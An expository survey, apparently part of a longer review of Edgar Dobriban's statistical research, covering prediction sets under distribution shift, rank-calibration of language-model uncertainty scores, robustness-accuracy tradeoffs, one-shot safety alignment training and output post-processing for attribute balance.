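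The intervals for the weights were also necessary. A version that treated the binned estimates as exact gave smaller sets, but it exceeded the error limit on sketches, paintings and infographics, where it missed between 10.3% and 10.7% of the labels. A cruder method that divides ε by the largest weight stayed within the limit, but it returned all 345 labels for clip art and for infographics.

The repair assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, that no input is vastly more common in the new setting than in the old one, and that the two distributions are smooth enough for the bins to be informative. Unlabelled data cannot confirm the first assumption, because the images would look the same even if their correct labels had changed.

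*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) handles the unknown weights differently. One of its procedures estimates the weights on one part of the data, applies rejection sampling to the other part, and then adds a correction term for error in those estimates. This procedure uses a large-sample approximation instead of the worst case over intervals, so its guarantee is approximate for any finite amount of data.

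### Label shift

Sometimes the frequency of each label changes, but the inputs with that label look the same as before. In a pandemic, for example, many more patients have the disease, but its symptoms may stay the same. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for this case, again without labels from the new setting.

Here each label needs only one weight, its new frequency divided by its old one. Suppose 10% of the old patients were ill, and a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so it flags 17% of the old patients overall. If it flags 31% of the new patients, and π is the new share of ill patients, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31, so π is 30%. Ill patients get a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3, and healthy patients get a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

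With more labels this becomes a system of linear equations, *Cw* = *q*. The matrix *C* records how often the classifier gives each prediction together with each true label in the old data, and *q* records how often it gives each prediction in the new data. Because both are estimates, Si and colleagues put a confidence interval around every entry (42 intervals for six labels) and carry the intervals through each step of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations. This gives an interval for each weight, which they pass to the 2021 algorithm.

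They tested the method on five datasets covering heart disease, chest X-rays, news articles and two kinds of everyday image. In the X-ray test, one of six diagnoses rose from 4.5% of cases to 44.5%, and the limit on misses was 30%. In the news test, one of four topics rose from 7.7% to 62.5%, and the limit was 5%. The method met its guarantee in every experiment. Only one main competitor also did so, and its sets were larger except when the shift was small and calibration data were limited. Methods that ignored the shift or treated the estimated weights as exact did not reliably keep misses within the limit.

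This repair fails if the cases with a given label start to look different, as when a new variant of a disease causes different symptoms. It also requires the old data to contain every label found in the new data, and the classifier to be reasonably accurate on each one. If the classifier is too inaccurate on some label, the equations have no stable solution and the algorithm stops without producing a threshold. The two methods assume different things stay the same, so an operator has to decide which kind of shift has occurred before choosing a repair.

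### Groups and attackers

A guarantee about the average can hide a failure on a minority. If a group makes up 10% of patients, prediction sets could miss the true diagnosis for everyone in it and for nobody else, and still meet a 10% limit. The DomainNet results show a milder version. Without correction, the sets missed 9.4% of labels across all styles, which is within the limit, but 36.3% on infographics. (The networks differed slightly between tests, so the comparison is approximate.)

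Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only on average. A guarantee for every individual input would be much stronger, but they consider it hard to achieve in practice. A guarantee for each of several named groups is more realistic, and they say their method extends to it easily, though each group needs enough calibration data of its own. When Si and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label on the heart data, the sets roughly met the limit for misses but were larger on average. Dobriban has continued to work on grouped data, and Wharton's list of his recent papers includes *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, written with Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lee.

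Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. The 2020 paper by Park and colleagues excludes inputs designed to fool the network. The 2021 paper tests one such attack, which makes tiny changes to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. An ordinary network misclassified 99.97% of the altered images. After training that also used unlabelled altered images, the error rate was 28%. The corrected prediction sets then missed 4.9% of the labels and contained 13.9 labels on average. The uncorrected sets missed 9.0%, also within the limit, so much of the protection probably came from the training.

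That experiment treats an attack as another kind of shift, which is reasonable when the attack is fixed in advance and the defender has examples of it. These conditions don't hold when attackers respond to the system. PAIR's final prompts, for instance, are the ones that got past the model, and weights estimated before the attack carry little information about them.

### Ranking free-text answers

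Prediction sets suit problems with a list of possible answers, but nobody can list every acceptable paragraph. Dobriban's review describes an alternative, a wrapper that deletes claims from a model's answer and uses reference answers from a calibration set to decide how many deletions are enough. Other language models usually delete and check the claims, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

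Another option is to give each response an uncertainty score. Ideally the score would be calibrated, so that of the answers given an 80% chance of being right, 80% are right. But many scores are not probabilities. The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the response was under the model. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing ("15 pages" and "fifteen pages") and measures how spread out the responses are across the groups. It can exceed 100, while some other scores never exceed 1.

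In *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li et al., 2024), Dobriban and his co-authors found that the usual ways of comparing uncertainty scores were unreliable. Most of them require the researcher to decide how good an answer must be to count as correct. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other scores when this threshold was low and better than them when it was high.

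Their alternative, rank-calibration, asks only that higher uncertainty go with lower average quality. Let *r*(*u*) be the average quality of responses with uncertainty *u*, and let *U* and *U*′ be the uncertainties of two independent responses. The rank-calibration error is

E_U | P_U′( r(U′) ≥ r(U) ) − P_U′( U′ ≤ U ) |.

For each response, the formula compares the proportion of responses whose expected quality is at least as high with the proportion whose uncertainty is no higher. If the ranking is right, the two proportions are equal. To estimate the error, Huang and colleagues sort the responses by uncertainty, divide them into groups of equal size and compare each group with the others. Here is a made-up example with five groups.

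| Group, from least to most uncertain | Average quality | Other groups at least as good | Other groups no more uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The second and third groups are in the wrong order, and the average difference is 0.1. A perfect ranking has an error of 0, and a continuous score unrelated to quality has an error of 0.5. A score that ranks responses exactly backwards also gets 0.5, so a high error can mean either that the score is useless or that it only needs its sign reversed. For a useless score, the estimated error is about a third instead of a half, because the group averages differ only by chance and fall in random order. Huang and colleagues say they have not analysed the estimate's statistical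 behaviour thoroughly.

They tested six scores on Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-3.5, using three sets of factual questions and, for GPT-3.5 only, a more open-ended dataset called Meadow. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, the negative log-likelihood had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.151 for eccentricity, which measures how much sampled responses differ in meaning. No score was best in every test. The next table shows four of the scores for the Llama-2 chat model, with answer quality measured by word overlap with a reference answer.

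| Score | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.211 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.051 |
| Degree (disagreement among samples) | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.027 |
| Eccentricity | 0.227 | 0.304 | 0.204 |

An operator who chose the negative log-likelihood for its TriviaQA result would have done badly on Natural Questions. The advice to test a score on the kind of question it will be used on does not depend on these old models.

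Huang and colleagues showed that a poor ranking can be improved by replacing each uncertainty value with one based on the average quality of its group in separate data. For GPT-3.5's semantic entropy, this cut the error from 0.059 to 0.026 on TriviaQA and from 0.113 to 0.063 on Meadow.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. One model might be right 99% of the time when most confident and 90% when least confident, while another goes from 30% to 5%. Both can have a rank-calibration error of zero. Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, a perfectly rank-calibrated score can be rescaled into a calibrated probability. Finding the right scale takes more labelled answers, possibly a great many, as Dobriban notes. Those labels must also be accurate. Huang and colleagues could not afford human ratings and relied on automatic measures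 of similarity and on ChatGPT's judgments, so the errors they report, like jailbreak success rates, depend partly on an automated judge.

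## What do robustness and safety cost in accuracy or helpfulness?

Making a prediction set larger makes it more reliable but less informative. Similarly, a classifier trained to withstand attacks may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a language model trained to be safe may be less helpful. Dobriban and his co-authors have calculated such trade-offs exactly in simple models, an approach that goes back to his early work on prediction with many variables.

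### Prediction with many variables

Classical statistics assumes that the number of data points, *n*, grows while the number of variables, *p*, stays fixed. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) let both grow, with *p*/*n* approaching a constant γ. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise with variance 1. The true weights are random, each with mean 0 and variance α²/*p*, so α² measures the total signal strength.

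Ridge regression estimates the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Dobriban and Wager derive the limit of its prediction error and show that the best penalty is γ/α², where γ is the number of variables divided by the number of data points and α² is the signal strength. If the signal is very strong and γ is below 1, the error approaches 1/(1 − γ) times the unavoidable noise, however the variables are correlated. The error is then twice the noise with half as many variables as data points, and ten times the noise with 90% as many.

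They also found that when γ is 1 and the penalty is optimal, the prediction error and the error in the estimated weights trade off exactly, with their product equal to α². Strongly correlated variables make the outcome easier to predict but make it harder to tell which variable is responsible.

Data augmentation is a way to get more out of limited data. Developers add altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored or rotated photographs. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, explain why this helps when the alterations leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Let *f*(*X*) be any quantity computed from the data, *g* a random alteration, and *f̄*(*X*) the average of *f*(*gX*) over all alterations. Since *gX* has the same distribution as *X*,

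Var *f*(*X*) = Var *f̄*(*X*) + E[Var(*f*(*gX*) | *X*)].

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging keeps the mean and never increases the variance. For example, if a quantity has a correlation of 0.6 between a photograph and its mirror image, averaging the two lowers its variance by 20%. The same argument applies to the training loss and its gradients, so averaging makes training less noisy.

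Often the invariance is only approximate. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so adding rotated copies with the old labels trains the model on errors. Averaging still reduces variance, but it adds a bias that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered data, so augmentation can do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues point out that adding random or adversarial noise to training examples is a different technique, because noise cannot leave the distribution exactly unchanged. Their result therefore does not imply that training against attacks improves ordinary accuracy.

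### Accuracy and attacks in a Gaussian model

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues study how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made robust to attack, using data that fall into two classes. An input *x* has label *y* = +1 with probability π and *y* = −1 otherwise. Given *y*, *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *y*μ and variance 1 in every direction. An attacker can move *x* by any distance up to ε. The ordinary error is the probability that the classifier labels *x* wrongly. The error under attack is the probability that some allowed move makes the classifier label it wrongly.

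For ordinary error, the best label depends only on which class is more likely at *x*. An attacker makes the labels of neighbouring points matter too, so nobody can choose the best label one point at a time. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when ε is smaller than the length of μ, the best classifier under attack is

*ŷ*(*x*) = sign( *x*ᵀμ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) − *q*/2 ), with *q* = ln((1 − π)/π).

When ε = 0, this is the usual best classifier. An attack has the same effect as moving each of the two class means toward the other by ε.

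The proof starts from an arbitrary classifier. Examples of the +1 class are vulnerable if they lie inside the region labelled −1 or within ε of it. Among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by ε. The proof therefore replaces each of the classifier's two regions with a half-space that has the same ordinary error. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, these half-spaces together cover all possible inputs, so trimming any overlap gives a linear classifier whose ordinary and robust errors are no higher than the original's.

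Consider a one-dimensional example with two equally common classes, whose means are +2 and −2, and an attack size of 1. A threshold of 0 minimizes both the ordinary error, which is 2.3%, and the error under attack, which is 15.9%. Preparing for the attack therefore does not reduce ordinary accuracy in this example.

If 90% of examples belong to the class with mean +2, the threshold with the lowest ordinary error is *q*/4, or about −0.55. Under attack, the effective means are +1 and −1, and the best threshold is *q*/2, or about −1.10. When the classes overlap more, an ambiguous input is weaker evidence for the rare class, so the classifier should choose that class less often.

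| Threshold | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Ordinary error, rare class | Error under attack, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | 1.2% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 32.6% |
| −0.80 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 11.5% | 42.1% |
| −1.10 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 18.4% | 53.9% |

No classifier of any kind has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest error under attack. But moving the threshold to −0.80 achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in error under attack, and adds only about a quarter of the ordinary error that the full reduction would add.

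All of the lost accuracy is in the rare class. Its examples do worse at the robust threshold even when they are under attack, because the overall error counts the common class nine times as heavily. If the rare class were patients with a serious disease, a hospital would probably not want this classifier. The effect can be more extreme with three classes. In an example where the middle class makes up 30% of the data, a classifier that never predicts that class does better under attack than the usual best classifier. A small change in the problem can also make the best robust classifier change abruptly.

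### What the model implies for deep networks

The theorem covers every classifier, including a deep network with unlimited data and computing power, so better training cannot remove the tradeoff. But it applies only to data that form two round normal distributions. Photographs do not, so the percentages in the example do not apply to them.

Others argue that the tradeoff is not inherent. If any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each input's label to every point within ε of it and make no errors, with or without an attack. On such data, a network that loses accuracy when trained for robustness does so because of its training method or too little data, and a better method could in principle fix this.

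Dobriban and colleagues note that normal distributions are not separated in this way, and that cutting off their tails to separate them would lead to a large test error. In the balanced example, this would mean discarding the 15.9% of each class that lies within 1 of the midpoint or on the other side of it. Which account fits a real task depends on how much its classes overlap at the given attack size. The theorem shows that a tradeoff can be unavoidable, but not that the losses seen in deep networks come from such a tradeoff.

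The model resembles jailbreaking even less, because it limits the attacker to small changes in a list of numbers, whereas PAIR can rewrite a prompt completely. Dobriban and his co-authors have studied a different tradeoff for language models, between helpfulness and safety.

### Choosing the weight on safety before training

Developers often train language models to maximise a reward for helpfulness. To make the models safe too, they can add a weighted safety score to that reward, but the right weight is hard to guess. Earlier methods adjusted the weight during training. Each adjustment required more training and new responses from the model, and the process was often unstable.

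Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the weight first and then train once. (Xinmeng Huang and Shuo Li were also the first two authors of the rank-calibration paper.) Let π₀ be the starting model, π the trained model, *r* the helpfulness reward and *g* the safety score. The aim is to maximise

E_π[*r*] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E_π[*g*] − E_π₀[*g*] ≥ *b*.

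KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the penalty for moving, and *b* is the required improvement in average safety.

For a fixed weight λ on safety, write *h* = *g* − E_π₀[*g*] − *b*, the amount by which a response exceeds the required average. The dual function *D*(λ) is the highest value of the objective plus λE_π[*h*] that any model can reach. It has a closed form:

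*D*(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_{y∼π₀}[ exp( (*r*(*x*,*y*) + λ*h*(*x*,*y*)) / β ) ] ].

The model that reaches this value gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) exp((*r* + λ*g*)/β). The formula involves only responses from the starting model, so a developer can generate and score one batch of them and use it to compute *D* for any weight without training anything.

The right weight is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises *D*. *D* is convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum reliably. The slope of *D* at λ is the average safety of the corresponding model minus the required level. The minimum is therefore where the model just meets the requirement, or at λ = 0 if the model already meets it there. This assumes that some model can exceed the required safety level.

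A small example has one prompt and two possible answers. One is helpful but unsafe (*r* = 1, *g* = 0) and the other is safe but unhelpful (*r* = 0, *g* = 1). The starting model gives each with probability 1/2, and β = 1. After training with weight λ, the probability of the safe answer is

e^λ / (e + e^λ).

With no weight on safety, the probability of a safe answer is 27%, so training for helpfulness alone makes the model less safe than it was. Raising that probability to 80% requires e^(λ−1) = 4, so the safety weight λ must be 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39. The probability of a helpful answer then falls from 73% to 20%.

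Helpfulness falls so steeply because no answer in this example is both safe and helpful. Suppose the starting model also has a third answer that is both (*r* = 1 and *g* = 1), and gives all three with equal probability. A weight of about 1.07 is then enough to make 80% of answers safe, and the share of helpful answers falls only from 84% to 78%. The loss of helpfulness depends heavily on whether the starting model already produces answers that are both safe and helpful.

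### Results and limits of one-shot training

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a version of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which contains about 27,000 training comparisons and 3,000 test comparisons. In each comparison, people marked which of two responses was safer and which was more helpful.

Their main algorithm, MoCAN, uses existing models to score helpfulness and safety. To find the weight, they scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then paired responses, labelled the one with the higher combined score as preferred, and trained the model on these artificial preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which works like ordinary supervised learning. A second algorithm, PECAN, first trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then derives the scores from their probabilities, so it needs no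 separate scoring models.

The dual function predicts how much safer each trained model should be. The table compares these predictions with 95% intervals measured on the test prompts.

| Weight on safety | Predicted change in safety score | Measured interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
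| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At the three largest weights, the middle of the interval is slightly below the prediction, so the method may narrowly miss a strict requirement.

They also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's. The comparison also included DPO for helpfulness alone, DPO for safety alone, and Safe-RLHF, which adjusts the safety weight during training. Larger safety weights made MoCAN's models safer and less helpful, but at any given level of helpfulness MoCAN was the safest method tested. PECAN did slightly worse, mainly because its two preliminary models predicted people's preferences imperfectly.

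Training took about 15 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a reported 20 hours on a more powerful one for an earlier constrained method. The calculated weight was more sensitive to the number of responses per prompt than to the number of prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the weight tended to be too large, which makes the model safer but less helpful. All the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and a single safety requirement, so they do not show how the method performs on models of today's size or with several requirements.

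The guarantee is about average safety, so, as with prediction sets, it can hold despite serious failures in a small share of cases. The average is also over a fixed set of prompts, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak looks for the prompts on which the model does worst.

The safety score comes from a trained model. Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the score weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size, and that the guarantee also weakens as the language model being trained moves away from its starting point. This matters because training favours responses with high scores, including those the scoring model overrates. The intervals in the table come from the same safety model that guided the training. They are good evidence that the weight calculation works, but weaker evidence that the responses are safer. The GPT-4-turbo comparison is a more independent check, though it also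 relies on an automated judge.

### Changing the mix of outputs without retraining

In the two-answer example, an operator could also reach 80% safe answers by selecting among the model's outputs without changing the model. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for attributes such as the gender of a person in a generated image. The user chooses a target distribution, and the algorithm draws the desired attributes from it at random, then queries the model until it has outputs that match.

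If the model produces attribute *i* with probability *p_i* and the target is *q_i*, one output takes an average of

Σ *q_i*/*p_i*

queries. For the two answers this is 0.8/0.5 + 0.2/0.5, or 2. Selection does not avoid the loss of helpfulness, since only 20% of the returned answers are helpful, as after training. It replaces the cost of training with a cost in queries for every answer.

If a model draws doctors as men 80% of the time, producing an even split takes an average of 3.125 queries per image. No algorithm that starts without knowing the model's rates can reach the target exactly with a lower average. In a large batch, the average falls to about 2.5 because spare images can be used later in the batch. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that stops once the mix is close enough to the target. In a simulation with eight attributes, about two queries per output removed most of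 the mismatch.

Their experiments with HiDream, an open image model, show why prompting alone may not be enough. When asked for 1,000 headshots of people working in medicine, the model produced only three of 16 combinations of gender, age and race, all young women. Telling it to choose a combination at random produced five, again all women. Requesting each combination by name produced all 16, and the images matched the request 97.4% of the time. Selection then removed nearly all the remaining mismatch, using about three queries per image. For group photographs of three people, the model followed such requests only 22% of the time, and a close match took about 12 queries per image.

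Requesting an attribute directly can take more queries than requesting it indirectly. GPT-5.5 had to invent patients from areas with different levels of social vulnerability, as measured by a US government index based on location. When the prompt asked for a particular quarter of the index, the model complied about 35% of the time, and matching an even distribution exactly took 21 queries per patient. When the prompt instead named a random county and did not mention the index, it took only 1.7 queries per patient.

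Selecting from a model's images cannot supply an attribute that the model never produces, and it doesn't add variety within a group. When two HiDream headshots showed people of the same gender, age and race, a face-recognition program judged them to be the same person 94.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for another model, Flux. A balanced set of HiDream images could therefore contain little more than one face per group.

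The method also relies on the image labels being correct, and GPT-5.5 supplied them. Jiang and colleagues describe a correction for labelling errors, but it requires knowing how often the labeller mistakes each attribute for each of the others. Even then, some targets cannot be reached if the labels are too inaccurate.
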